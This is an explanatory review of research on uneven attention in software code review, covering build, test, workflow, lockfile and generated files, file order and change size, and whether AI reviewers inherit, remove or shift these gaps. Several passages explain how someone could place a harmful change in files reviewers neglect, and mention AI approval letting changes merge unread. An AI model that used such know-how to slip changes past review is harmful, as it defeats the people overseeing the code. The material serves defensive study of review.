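# Uneven attention in code review, and whether AI reviewers inherit, remove or shift it

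## How code review works and how attention in it is measured

In code review, someone, usually not the author, reads a proposed software change before a project accepts it. Reviewers look for defects, ask for clearer code and learn what their colleagues are working on. Both companies and open-source projects rely on code review. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, Yang, Gao and colleagues' survey of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, divides the process into six steps: a developer creates a change, the project assigns reviewers, the reviewers comment, the developer revises, a reviewer approves, and the developer merges the change into the main body of code.

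Code review used to follow a stricter procedure. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, in which a moderator led a small team through a meeting and no work passed until someone had checked the corrections against a written list. Later studies found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, before the meeting. Meanwhile, open-source projects showed that scattered volunteers could review each other's work by email. GitHub, which hosts software projects, launched in 2008 and made the pull request the usual form of review. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's files, submitted for review on a web page. Reviewers are largely free to decide which parts of it to read and how closely.

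### One change, from submission to merge

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop writes code to give returning customers a discount and opens a pull request with ten files. Five hold production code, the code that runs when customers use the shop. The other five are a test file, a build specification, a workflow file, a lockfile and a generated file.

Automated jobs usually build the program and run its tests before a person looks at the change. The reviewer then opens the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, grouped by file. The common review tools list the files alphabetically, as Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) explain in *First Come First Served*, so the order doesn't reflect importance. In the shop's change, the workflow file comes first and the discount calculation seventh.

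The reviewer asks whether a customer's first order counts towards the discount, and suggests a clearer name for a variable. The developer answers, corrects the code and uploads a new version. On GitHub, a reviewer submits each review as a comment, an approval or a request for changes. Administrators can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a change. They can also name code owners, from whom GitHub requests a review when a change affects their files. The shop's reviewer approves the new version, and the developer merges it.

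Two comments on the shop's ten files is an ordinary result, though the approval covers all ten. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, report an average of two or three comments per request in open-source projects. At that rate, at least seven of ten files get no comment. Of the 219,476 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected from 138 Java projects, only 26,685, about 12%, had a review comment from a person.

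### What each kind of file can do

Production code runs with the shop's own access to orders and customer details, so a mistake in it affects customers directly. Test code checks that production code behaves as intended. It runs on developers' computers and on the machines that check new changes. Customers don't normally run it, but a faulty test can fail to catch a mistake in production code.

The build specification lists the files and commands that tools use to turn source code into the finished program. An error in it can alter the program even when every line of production code is correct. A workflow file defines the automated jobs that the hosting service runs, such as testing each change or publishing a release. GitHub warns that workflows "can be privileged and have access to sensitive secrets", meaning credentials such as the keys for publishing software.

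A lockfile fixes the exact versions of the outside packages that the project installs. It contains no program logic, but code from those packages runs as part of the shop. A generated file is a tool's output from other files, and it may run just as hand-written code does. It can be very long, and the practical way to check it is often to rerun the tool and compare the output.

The damage a file can do depends little on how much it looks like program code, yet reviewers discuss build files less than production code.

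### Four stand-ins for attention

Nobody can observe attention directly. Researchers work from traces that it may leave, and each kind of trace can mislead.

**Comments per file** are public, and researchers can count them across hundreds of thousands of changes, but a file without comments is hard to interpret. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) point out in *Does Order Matter?* that the file may be correct, or the reviewer may have read it without remarking on it, overlooked it, or been fatigued by the time they reached it. A reviewer who studied all the files without comments and found them correct would leave the same public record as one who opened none of them. Counts can also understate how many places a reviewer wanted corrected, because one comment may ask for the same correction in several places. Fregnan and colleagues found this in eight of the 100 pull requests they checked by hand.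 Comment counts can support comparisons between large groups of files, preferably of similar length, but they are poor evidence about any single file.

**Time on screen** is measured in experiments. Fregnan and colleagues had 106 developers review a five-file change in a web tool that logged which files were visible. The first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. These times can include interruptions, when a file is visible but the reviewer isn't reading it, so for this comparison the researchers left out participants who reported more than ten minutes of interruptions.

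Eye tracking measures attention in finer detail. In the usual method, described in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software records a fixation when the eye rests on a point for more than 200 milliseconds, then adds up the fixations inside an area of interest, such as one function. The equipment in *An Eye for Trust* (2026) could detect which line of code a participant was looking at. Measuring gaze this precisely limits studies to small samples, and that one had 37 participants. A long fixation can also reflect either care or confusion, and its length doesn't show which.

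Ordinary project records don't include reading time. They show only the wait between a pull request and its review, which can grow even when reviewers read less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The median wait rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Over the same reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's work. The researchers think the changes sat longer in a queue and reviewers read them less actively. The figures fit that explanation, but the study did not measure reading directly.

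**Seeded defects** are known mistakes that an experimenter puts into a change to see who finds them. This tests whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a reviewer's silence can be counted as a miss because the mistake is known to be there. Fregnan and colleagues used two defects. One was a discount rule that left out customers at one membership level, contrary to its documentation. The other was a missing "break" statement, which makes a program run on into the next case in a list of alternatives. Participants got credit only for a remark near the defect that clearly described it, and about half found each one. File position affected whether they found the discount error but had no clear effect on whether they found the missing statement.

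A plausible reason is that finding the discount error requires carefully comparing the code with the documentation, while the missing break statement is a familiar pattern. One participant who spotted it wrote, "I am accustomed to looking for break statements on every switch expression". A reader with that habit can catch the defect while skimming, and an attentive reader can still miss a harder one, so the score reflects difficulty and experience as well as attention.

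**Later bug fixes** allow a test on real projects. Rahman and colleagues took each file in a pull request and looked at the next pull request that changed it. If a commit there (a saved step in the work) touched the file and had a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in its message, they labelled the file as having carried a hidden bug through the earlier review. They applied this label to 57.49% of 756,814 file instances, a rate high enough to suggest that it includes a good deal of routine maintenance. Two experienced developers checked 384 commit messages by hand and almost always agreed with the sorting into fixes and other work. Their check does not establish that the bug existed at the earlier review, or that a reviewer could have seen it. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that the fix may concern an older defect or a later requirement.

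These indirect measures of attention fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a large sample of any one. The main strength of the study by Fregnan and colleagues is that it combined comments, screen time and seeded defects.

### The four parts of an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is a language model and its surrounding software, which together read a code change and comment on it or approve it. Its four parts are the model, the rules that determine the model's input, the instructions, and the action it may take. GitHub publicly documents all four for its product, Copilot code review.

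An AI reviewer can use more than one model. GitHub uses a mix of models that customers cannot switch. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a tier in which eight review agents examine one change and the product combines their findings. The effort spent on each change can also vary. *Copilot code review* (GitHub, 2026) describes an adaptive setting that gives routine changes a quick pass, so whatever sorts changes into routine and demanding already distributes attention.

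The selection rules determine which of the changed files the model receives and what else it can read. Copilot can search the whole project for context, but it skips some types of file by default. A path filter is a rule that excludes files by name or location. If one covers the shop's lockfile, a better model will not help with that file.

Instructions tell the model what to look for and how to go about it, and a project can add its own, for all files or for particular folders. Their wording can affect both the cost and the quality of reviews. GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that engineers replaced the product's search tools with better-maintained ones and found, in internal tests, that reviews cost more and caught fewer problems. Logs showed the reviewer browsing widely through projects when it should have started from the diff. The engineers kept the new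 tools and rewrote the instructions. Average cost then fell to roughly 20% below its level before the switch. GitHub says review quality was the same as before the switch but gives no figures for it.

The last part is the action, where the reviewer may comment on the change, block it or approve it. By default, Copilot on GitHub only leaves a comment, which neither approves nor blocks the change. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approval count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. If a project requires only one approval, turning the option on means the shop's change could go through without anyone having read it, whereas a person would otherwise still have to approve it.

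AI reviewers are easier to study than people in one respect, because their logs record which files they opened. But an opened file may have no effect on the result. Earlier versions of Copilot finalized their findings only at the end of a review, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that this often led to "forgetting".

### Inherit, remove or shift

Suppose each of the ten files in the shop's change contains one mistake. The human reviewer, working alone, finds four of the five in production code and one of the five elsewhere. The project then adds an AI reviewer, and someone counts the mistakes that at least one of them finds. The table gives three invented outcomes.

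| | Found in 5 production files | Found in 5 other files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer alone | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| With AI: gap inherited | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| With AI: gap removed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| With AI: gap shifted | 2 | 5 | 7 |

When the AI reviewer inherits the gap, review may well improve, as it does here, but the difference of three mistakes between the two groups of files remains. This could happen if the AI reviewer skipped or skimmed the files that people neglect. When it removes the gap, review works equally well for both groups. When it shifts the gap, the AI reviewer finds every mistake outside production code, but the human reviewer relies on its help and reads production code less carefully than before, so production code becomes the weak spot.

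Vendors and researchers often summarize an AI reviewer by its overall detection rate, but that rate does not show whether the reviewer has inherited uneven attention or shifted it, because the total is the same in both cases.

A gap in attention can also shift along lines other than file type, such as the severity of the issue. Kamalı and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers with AI help raised more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. A table that counted mistakes only by file would show this as an improvement.

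### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate harm

Most studies of review measure how well it catches honest mistakes. Fregnan and colleagues chose their two defects because programmers commonly make them. Rahman and colleagues' labels depend on someone later noticing and fixing a problem, so a file with an undiscovered harmful change can be marked clean. Their data also contain only merged pull requests, so any change that a reviewer blocked is missing.

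The distinction matters because honest authors do not choose where their mistakes fall. In the shop example, the human reviewer alone finds half the mistakes, and that average is a reasonable forecast if mistakes fall evenly across the ten files. Someone who wants a harmful change accepted can aim for the files where the reviewer finds one in five. They can also make the change look correct, so that even a close reading is less likely to catch it. Their choice is limited because the change has to do its harm from wherever it sits, they may not know what the reviewer reads, and an edit that seems out of place can draw attention. How these pressures balance has to be measured, and detection rates for honest mistakes do not measure it.

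## What review records show about kinds of file

Large studies of public review records found that reviewers comment on build specifications about half as often as on production code. Test code also gets fewer comments than production code, but mostly when both are part of the same change. There appear to be no comparable counts for workflow files, lockfiles or generated files.

### Build specifications

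*Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) analysed 502,931 changes from the open-source communities Qt, which makes a toolkit for writing applications, and Eclipse, which makes a programming environment. Both review changes in Gerrit, a tool that normally requires a review before a change enters the project. The sample contained only merged changes that had at least one reviewer besides the author and touched no more than 50 files. The researchers ignored comments from bots and from the author of the change.

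They sorted files by name and extension into production code, test code and build specifications, and ignored the rest. They then made each comparison twice, once using changes that touched both kinds of file, so that the same reviewers were given both, and once using changes that touched only one kind.

When build specifications and production code changed together, reviewers commented on 7.18% of the build files and 14.18% of the production files. The odds of a comment (files with a comment divided by files without) were 2.14 times as high for production code as for build specifications. When the two kinds of file changed separately, reviewers commented on 5.87% of build files and about 11.5% of production files, an odds ratio of 2.09. (The published table gives 16.61% for production code, but its counts of files with and without comments work out at 11.5%, which also fits the odds ratio.)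 Test code also had higher odds of a comment than build specifications, with ratios of 2.02 when they changed together and 2.30 when they changed separately.

Comments on build specifications also pointed out defects more often than the comments examined in earlier studies. The researchers read 500 build comments and classed 29.6% as pointing out a defect, compared with 14% in an earlier sample from Microsoft and 9% for test code. The size of the difference is uncertain because other people sorted the comments in those studies, and the Microsoft sample came from different projects. Adjusting for kinds of comment that were missing from the build sample reduces the gap with the Microsoft sample from 15.6 percentage points to 9.7.

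If 7.18% of build files get a comment and 29.6% of comments concern defects, reviewers point out a defect in about two of every 100 build files. The same calculation for production code gives two or three, depending on whether it includes the adjustment. These figures are only a rough indication, because the calculation uses a rate from another company and treats each file as having one discussion. They suggest that much of the gap in comments consists of questions and suggestions about style, which reviewers offer more freely on production code. They don't measure how many defects each kind of file contained, or how many the reviewers missed.

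More comments don't guarantee a better result. Rahman and colleagues found that files they later labelled as buggy had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment during review, after adjusting for the number of files in the change. Reviewers apparently paid those files slightly more attention, but the problems still got through review.

Nejati and colleagues interviewed nine developers, with one to 40 years of experience, to find out why build specifications attract so few comments. Eight said reviewing build specifications was at least as important as reviewing other code. Eight also said most developers pay little attention to build systems, and seven mentioned a lack of expertise. One Qt developer said colleagues regard build tools as a "necessary evil". Significant changes therefore go to a small group of build maintainers. One maintainer said that when a team notices a build change, "they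 might just add us" and leave the review to the maintainers.

Some reviewers also rely on running the build, which is the only practical way to test a build change. One interviewee saw little need for anything more: "All I care about is the ability of building my program". A Qt build maintainer disagreed, saying that a successful build indicates only that "maybe this is an OK change". The maintainer was thinking of code that becomes hard to maintain, but the point applies even more to deliberate harm, because a harmful change can build without errors.

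An AI reviewer that knows the build language could supply some of the missing expertise. It would still have to work out effects that the diff doesn't show, because a small edit to a build specification can change how tools process many other files. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?*, from the same research group, proposes an experiment on this problem. Developers would judge build changes with and without BuiScout, a tool that traces how a change spreads through the build. The experiment would measure how accurate their answers are and how long they take.

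### The objection from Qt's developers

Before the study came out, some of the people it described disputed it. In *Code Review of Build File Changes*, a thread on Qt's developer mailing list, Nejati (2022) announced that build changes were two to four times less likely to be discussed, and asked for volunteers to interview. The ratios in the published paper are all close to two. Macieira (2022), a software architect at Intel, replied that the finding was unproven and that only two people in the project could review build changes. Macieira later described talking build changes over in a chat channel before submitting them, which left nothing to discuss in the review. Hilsheimer (2022) expected a shortage of reviewers to slow reviews rather than reduce discussion, but pointed out that the build system's main contributors shared an office.

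Welbourne (2022) offered the most serious alternative explanation, guessing that many build changes are trivial, such as adding a new source file to a list or copying one folder's configuration to another and altering a few details. "It is no surprise that these get no comment in review", Welbourne wrote, and a fair comparison would have to match changes by complexity. Nejati replied on the mailing list that the comparison covered several combinations of files, but did not address complexity. The published paper leaves out changes to more than 50 files but doesn't otherwise control for complexity.

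The paper's figures allow a partial test of this objection. Developers usually add a file to a list when they write that file, so such edits should be most common in changes that touch both production code and build specifications. If these edits explained the whole gap, the gap should shrink in changes that touch only build specifications. It barely does, going from 2.14 to 2.09, and the gap with test code widens. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a change to a build specification alone can also be trivial, such as a new version number.

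The length of the discussions fits Welbourne's account better. Among files that changed separately and received any comments, build specifications averaged 3.36 comments and production files 3.62, a negligible difference. We would expect this if many routine edits drew no comments while a smaller number of substantial ones got a normal discussion. We would also expect it if most reviewers skipped build files and the few experts read them properly, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

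The data are less favourable to Macieira's first point. Changes to build specifications alone averaged 2.52 reviewers, compared with 2.17 for changes to production code alone. Build changes did not lack listed reviewers, although the interviews suggest that some of those reviewers left the work to a build maintainer. Gerrit does not record conversations in chat channels or in person, so analysis of its records cannot rule them out.

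The gap in comments is therefore well established for these two communities, but how much of it reflects careless reading is unknown. Comparing build and production changes with similar numbers of lines and similar kinds of edit would help a lot in finding out. Welbourne's explanation is reassuring about honest mistakes, because an easy change needs little discussion, but much less reassuring about attackers. If reviewers approve routine-looking edits with little scrutiny, a harmful edit that looks routine is also more likely to be approved.

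### Test code beside production code

Reviews of test code show more clearly how reviewers choose between files. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) examined more than 300,000 reviews from Eclipse, Qt and OpenStack, a project that makes cloud software. To find out whether tests need review at all, they first built a statistical model of which files in a sample of these projects' code had defects that developers later fixed. Of the nine characteristics in the model, whether a file was a test helped least in predicting defects, far less than how much the file had recently changed. So reviewers can't justify passing over tests by assuming that tests contain fewer defects.

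When a change included both tests and production code, reviewers commented on 29% of the test files and 43% of the production files, an odds ratio of 1.90. Both rates are much higher than those in the study of build specifications, mainly because Spadini and colleagues counted only reviews with at least one comment. When a change contained only tests, however, reviewers commented on 48% of the files, compared with 44% when it contained only production code.

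Interviews with 12 developers help explain this. Seven said they start with the production code and three with the tests. Those who start with production code see little point in checking whether the tests cover every case if the change itself turns out to be wrong. Developers also complained of unrealistic time limits, and reviewers who start with production code will neglect the tests if they run out of time.

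OpenStack supplied 89% of the comments that the researchers collected (894,762 of 1,010,410), so these results mostly reflect one project. Nejati and colleagues' data, which don't include OpenStack, show a weaker form of the same pattern.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the comparison on GitHub, where each project decides whether to require review. They chose six large projects in six programming languages: Pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow. They started with 213,511 pull requests and kept the 68,892 that had a reviewer's comment and changed at least one production or test file. In pull requests that changed both kinds of file, reviewers commented on 35.90% of production files and 26.71% of test files.

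In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means reviewers were more likely to comment on production code than on the other kind of file.

| Compared with production code | In the same change | In separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Build specifications: Qt, Eclipse | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| Test code: Qt, Eclipse | 1.34 | 0.91 |
| Test code: Qt, Eclipse, OpenStack | 1.90 | 0.86 |
| Test code: six GitHub projects | 1.54 | 1.05 |

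In all three comparisons of test code, the gap nearly disappears or reverses when tests are submitted on their own, but this doesn't happen for build specifications. A project could therefore get more discussion of its tests by asking for them in a separate change. This would probably do little for build specifications, because reviewers lack knowledge of them or see nothing worth discussing. None of the studies tried requiring separate test changes, and reviewers might treat such changes differently once they became routine.

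Sun and colleagues conclude that attention is more evenly spread on GitHub than on Gerrit. The overall ratio supports that, but the ratio varies more between projects than between the two platforms. When tests and production code changed together, TensorFlow's ratio was 0.94, slightly in favour of tests, while VSCode's was about 2.9. Only 236 of VSCode's 24,796 review comments, about 1%, concerned test files. With six projects, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. An attacker would learn more about where a project's reviewers comment from that project's public record than from these averages.

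The comments also differed in content. On GitHub, 54.8% of a sample of comments on tests suggested improvements to the code and 5.5% pointed out defects. On Gerrit, Spadini and colleagues had found 35% and 9%, respectively.

Sun and colleagues also found that, in 6,166 pull requests that changed both tests and production code, the first comment was on a test file only 25.67% of the time. They took this as evidence that most reviewers start with production code, in line with the earlier interviews. The figure confirms that reviewers comment more on production code, but it is weak evidence about the order in which they read. Tests received about 24% of all comments in changes of this kind, so the first comment was about as likely to be on a test as any other comment. Reviewers may also read the tests first and have nothing to say about them, and tests often come late in the alphabetical list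 of files.

### What happened when GitHub Actions arrived

GitHub Actions, the automation service GitHub introduced in 2019, runs the jobs in a project's workflow files, usually including the tests, and shows the reviewer whether they passed. Sun and colleagues asked whether reviewers then paid less attention to the tests themselves. The case is a useful precedent for AI review because people kept reviewing after a machine had taken over part of the checking.

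They compared the 12 months before each project added its first workflow file with the 12 months after, leaving out 15 days on either side of that date. For each month they calculated the odds ratio between production and test code. They then looked for a sudden step in the ratio at the date of adoption, using a model that allowed for existing trends and lasting differences between projects.

Across all six projects, the ratio rose by about a third in favour of production code, but the estimate was so uncertain that chance could easily explain the rise (p = 0.537). When the researchers left out VSCode, the rise was about 39% and chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). They report both results. Dropping a project after seeing the data calls for caution, but there is a reasonable case for it here. VSCode's tests have so few comments that a handful more or fewer can change its monthly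 ratio substantially, and leaving it out changed the precision of the estimate much more than its size.

Sun and colleagues describe the effect as short-lived because they found no continuing trend after the step. But the ratio didn't drift back towards its earlier course either, so the effect may have lasted. They also suggest that projects gave their tests extra attention while preparing for the switch. If so, part of the apparent move towards production code was a return to normal.

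In Pandas and Spark, both the share of changed test files that received a comment and the number of comments per test file fell immediately after adoption, and in Spark they continued to fall. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the typical pull request had almost no comments on its tests before adoption, so commenting could not have fallen much.

The case for a real effect thus rests mostly on two projects, and the study had no comparison group of projects that didn't adopt GitHub Actions. Pandas and Spark both adopted it in the second half of 2019, so the following year included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted much other work. Many projects on GitHub had already used other services to run their tests, so for them adding the workflow file would have meant switching services more than starting to automate. What reviewers wrote about tests didn't clearly change either. In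 a sample of 770 comments, those about defects became rarer, but the overall mix of topics was not significantly different (p = 0.184).

The mechanism is still plausible. An automated run shows that the tests pass, but not that they would fail if the production code were wrong, and finding that out is a large part of reviewing a test. If reviewers in Pandas and Spark took the passing result as a reason to read the tests less, they gave up a check that the automated run didn't provide. A mistake or deliberate change that made a test too lenient would then get through both the automated run and the lighter review.

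An AI reviewer can comment on what a test checks, so it might replace some of the reading that people no longer do. Its comments might also persuade people to read even less. Sun and colleagues' results don't show which effect is larger, but they do show that measuring it is difficult, because reviewers may already have changed their habits in response to older automation. The researchers warn that a before-and-after study could wrongly attribute those changes to AI.

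### Files that the counts leave out

Infrastructure code describes the servers, networks and settings that software needs, so that tools can set them up automatically. Bessghaier, Ouni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards understanding code review practices for infrastructure-as-code*, examined how OpenStack's developers review it, because review practices may vary with the type of code and little was known about this type. OpenStack is unusual in that its product is itself cloud infrastructure. Its reviewers probably know such files better than reviewers at an online shop would, so a finding from one may not apply to the other.

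The survey by Yang and colleagues mentions documentation, test code and infrastructure code as specialized material that researchers have studied in review, but not workflow files, lockfiles or generated files. The large comparisons of build and test code can't fill this gap because they exclude most such files. Nejati and colleagues disregarded everything outside their three categories, Spadini and colleagues excluded configuration files, and Sun and colleagues dropped pull requests that changed only configuration files.

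**Workflow files** were involved in the breach of the to-do-list service Todoist. The closest evidence on how reviewers treat them covers how often they change and whether projects accept the changes. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) reports a median of 22 commits to workflow files per project, and more than 121 in a tenth of projects. Reviewers in a typical project therefore see these files occasionally but get limited practice with them.

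Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, compared merge rates for 33,580 pull requests written by five AI coding agents. Projects merged 67.77% of those that changed the configuration of automated jobs, nearly always a GitHub workflow file, and 71.80% of the rest. Ghaleb suggests that reviewers may examine the configuration changes slightly more strictly. That is doubtful, because three of the five agents had higher merge rates when they changed such files. For GitHub's Copilot the difference was large, 58.67% against 40.92%. The overall gap may mostly reflect which agents wrote which changes. Merge rates also don't measure how closely anyone read the file.

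**Dependency updates** replace one version of an outside package with another. In the pull request, an update may appear as a few new version numbers in a lockfile, while the changed code is in the package, not in the diff. No one seems to have counted how often reviewers comment on lockfiles. Nejati and colleagues read 500 review comments on build specifications, and 32 concerned libraries and plugins or the versions of outside components. We can't tell whether that is few without knowing how many of the changes involved such components.

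*Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) examined recent updates to the most downloaded packages from four public collections, including npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In 52.5% of the updates, only part of the code had been reviewed. A reviewer who approves a new version number might assume that the package's own project has already checked the new code, and can therefore admit code that only its author has read.

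Some developers would like to do without that approval too. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) surveyed users of Dependabot, a GitHub tool that opens pull requests for dependency updates. Some said that a project with good tests has little to review in an update, and that they would prefer Dependabot to merge it automatically once the tests pass. This would save work on mostly harmless changes, but the tests check whether the project still works, and a package can pass them while doing harm that the tests don't cover. Another 29 respondents wanted Dependabot to group several updates in one pull request, which would give reviewers fewer requests to open but more packages to consider in each. One asked for updates to appear in the hand-written list of packages as well as in the lockfile, so that the change would be explicit.

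**Generated files** raise a similar difficulty. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* also looked for files in the published packages that could not be traced to the project's source code. Updates on npm and PyPI commonly contained them, often legitimately, because a tool had converted or compiled the code before publication. These files may have no reviewed original to compare with the published version, and to check one, a reviewer would first have to find out how its author produced it.

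## What review records show about change size and file order

As a change includes more files, reviewers comment on a smaller share of them. They also comment less on files near the end of the list than on files near the top, though this effect is weaker. Public records support both findings well, but they are less reliable evidence on whether reviewers miss more defects in larger changes and later files, because the available measures of later defects are crude.

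### Place in the list

Besides running their experiment, Fregnan and colleagues analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. For each file they recorded its position, the lines added and deleted, whether it was a test, and how many people commented on the pull request. They left out comments from bots and counted only the first comment in each thread, because a thread can grow long for reasons unrelated to the file's position. In pull requests of two to ten files, comments became less frequent from the top of the file list to the bottom.

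Test files tend to come late in the alphabet, and reviewers comment less on tests anyway, so that pattern alone doesn't show that position matters. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of position while holding the other recorded characteristics constant. They used a hurdle model, which suits data in which most files have no comments. The first part estimates the odds that a file clears the hurdle of getting any comment. The second part estimates how many comments a file gets if it gets any. A characteristic can affect one estimate and not the other. For example, if reviewers skipped half the test files but discussed the rest as fully as production code, being a test would lower a file's odds of getting a comment but wouldn't change the second estimate.

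Later files did worse in both parts. The model covered pull requests with at least three files, all of them Java. It expressed position as a fraction of the list, so the first of five files counts as 0.2 and the last as 1. The published coefficients imply that the last of five files had about 24% lower odds of getting a comment than the first. Test files had about half the odds of other files, so in a five-file list, being a test file lowered the odds more than being last did.

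These figures cover the whole review, during which a developer may upload several versions. When the researchers looked only at the first version and its comments, the difference between the first and last of five files was about 16%, so part of the gap seems to arise in later rounds.

Jones (2022) fitted a different model to the same records in *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*. Among pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment, each successive file had about 16% fewer comments, so the fifth file would get half as many as the first. The model explained 36% of the variation in comments, and it ignored the contents of files except for whether they were tests. Jones called it "a rough guide". Each additional commenter multiplied the number of comments by 2.4, and Jones suggested that important files may simply attract more people.

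In a comment on the original post on Jones's blog, The Shape of Code, a reader named David Bakin objected that much reviewing leaves no public trace. At many companies where Bakin had worked, a reviewer who got an oversized or confusing change would walk over to the author and ask them to split it up. The most skilled reviewers may be the most likely to do this, in which case the written comments come disproportionately from everyone else. This could distort comparisons between small and large changes, but it's a less convincing explanation for differences between files in the same change.

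Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, also found a significant but weak link between a file's position and comments. They then compared file orders by how close to the top each put the files that reviewers had commented on. Alphabetical order did slightly better than random order, but that result is partly circular, because reviewers had seen the files in alphabetical order, which may itself have drawn their comments to the early ones. On two of three measures, the number of changed lines predicted comments better than the alphabetical order reviewers had seen.

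Early files may also differ from late ones in ways that none of these models captured. For example, Rahman and colleagues suggest that shared, heavily used code may often have names that come early in the alphabet. Review records can't fully separate the effect of a file's position from the effect of its content, so Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment that switched the same defects between first and last place.

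### The order reviewers follow

If reviewers tire or run out of time, files late in the list get less attention only to the extent that reviewers work through the list in order. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) used comment times to measure how often they do. They examined one reviewer's comments from the first review round of each of 23,241 pull requests in 100 Java and Python projects. In 44.6% of these reviews, the reviewer commented out of order, meaning that they went back at least once to comment on a file higher in the list.

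The figure is lower than random order would produce, so reviewers followed the list more closely than chance would predict. In random order, a reviewer who commented on two files would step back half the time, and one who commented on three would do so five times in six.

Reviewers also followed the default order more closely in larger reviews. Among out-of-order reviews with comments on three files, 77% did not start with the file listed highest of the three. Random order would give 80%, so these reviewers showed little sign of starting at the top. Among those with comments on ten files, only 49% did not start with the highest, compared with about 90% for random order. Bouraffa and colleagues think reviewers fall back on the default order when a review is large.

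The researchers looked for other orders that might explain the out-of-order reviews. Of these reviews, 20.6% went from the largest edit to the smallest, and 17.6% went from the file whose changes best matched the pull request's title and description to the one that matched them least. Where reviewers had commented on both tests and production code, 29% dealt with all the tests first. Most of the matches with edit size came from reviews with few commented files, where a match can easily be accidental. With two commented files, a reviewer who comments on them out of order has an even chance of matching any unrelated order. Almost none of the larger reviews followed edit size or similarity to the description.

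Out-of-order reviews had comments on 42.1% of the changed files, compared with 39.0% for reviews in list order. Bouraffa and colleagues therefore suggest that review tools encourage reviewers to depart from the list order. But commenting on more files could easily lead to out-of-order review instead, since it gives a reviewer more chances to go back to an earlier file. This could also explain why out-of-order reviews ended in approval slightly less often, because a reviewer with more objections will usually comment in more places.

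### Larger changes, fewer comments per file

The largest study of change size, by Rahman and colleagues, covers 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 projects in five programming languages. Their hurdle model is simpler than the one used for the Java projects. It includes only the number of files in the pull request and whether each file later appeared in a bug fix, so it doesn't account for file position.

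Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. A file with a 50% chance of getting a comment has odds of 1. Ten more files would reduce those odds to about 0.40 (0.913^10), which is a chance of about 29%. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes and for a file that starts with a 10% chance.

| Extra files in the change | Chance of a comment, starting at 50% | Chance of a comment, starting at 10% |
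|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 39% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 29% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 14% | 1.8% |

A larger change can still get more comments in total. If each file in a two-file change has a 50% chance of getting a comment, reviewers comment on one file on average and leave the other without comment. If each file in a 12-file change has a 29% chance, they comment on about 3.5 files on average and leave about 8.5 without comment. Files that did get comments also got about 1.7% fewer for each additional file in the change.

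Limited attention could explain this, but so could easier edits. According to a handout from Google's testing blog, changing one detail of a widely used function can mean editing dozens of files at once. A reviewer who understands the first few edits has little to say about the rest. The model doesn't account for the number of lines changed or the kind of change, so the 8.7% probably reflects both limited attention and repetitive edits. Comparing large repetitive changes with equally large varied ones would help separate the two effects, but none of these studies did that.

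### Later bug fixes

Comments matter mainly if they prevent defects. Rahman and colleagues tested this with a hidden-bug label, which marks a file if the next pull request to change it included a fix to that file. The label applied to 57% of file instances. Routine maintenance is one reason to qualify that rate, and another is that a file entered the data only if a later pull request changed it again. Judging by the number of pull requests in each size group, the full set contained at least 1.7 million file changes, of which the researchers analysed 756,814. If none of the others hid a bug, the rate across all changed files would be 26% at most.

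Later files had the label slightly more often, with the rate rising from 56.7% at position 1 to 61.5% at position 30. Files with the label had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for files without it. Across the whole list, the correlation between position and the label was 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation. This relationship is tiny, but it is statistically significant because the sample is so large.

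Some of the rise may come from change size, because only a pull request with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file. When the researchers compared files by relative position instead, which largely avoids this problem, the association was still weak, at 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, so position is almost useless for locating a bug in a single change. They argue that small effects can add up, since every reviewer of every multi-file change sees some default order. That would be a good reason to change the order if the order caused the bugs, but they acknowledge that they found only an association.

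Pull requests with two or three files had later-bug rates above 60%, and those with 20 or more had rates above 59%. The rate dropped around ten files, reaching 35.1% at exactly ten. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, very large ones overload them, and those in between offer the best balance. They also warn against treating ten files as a target.

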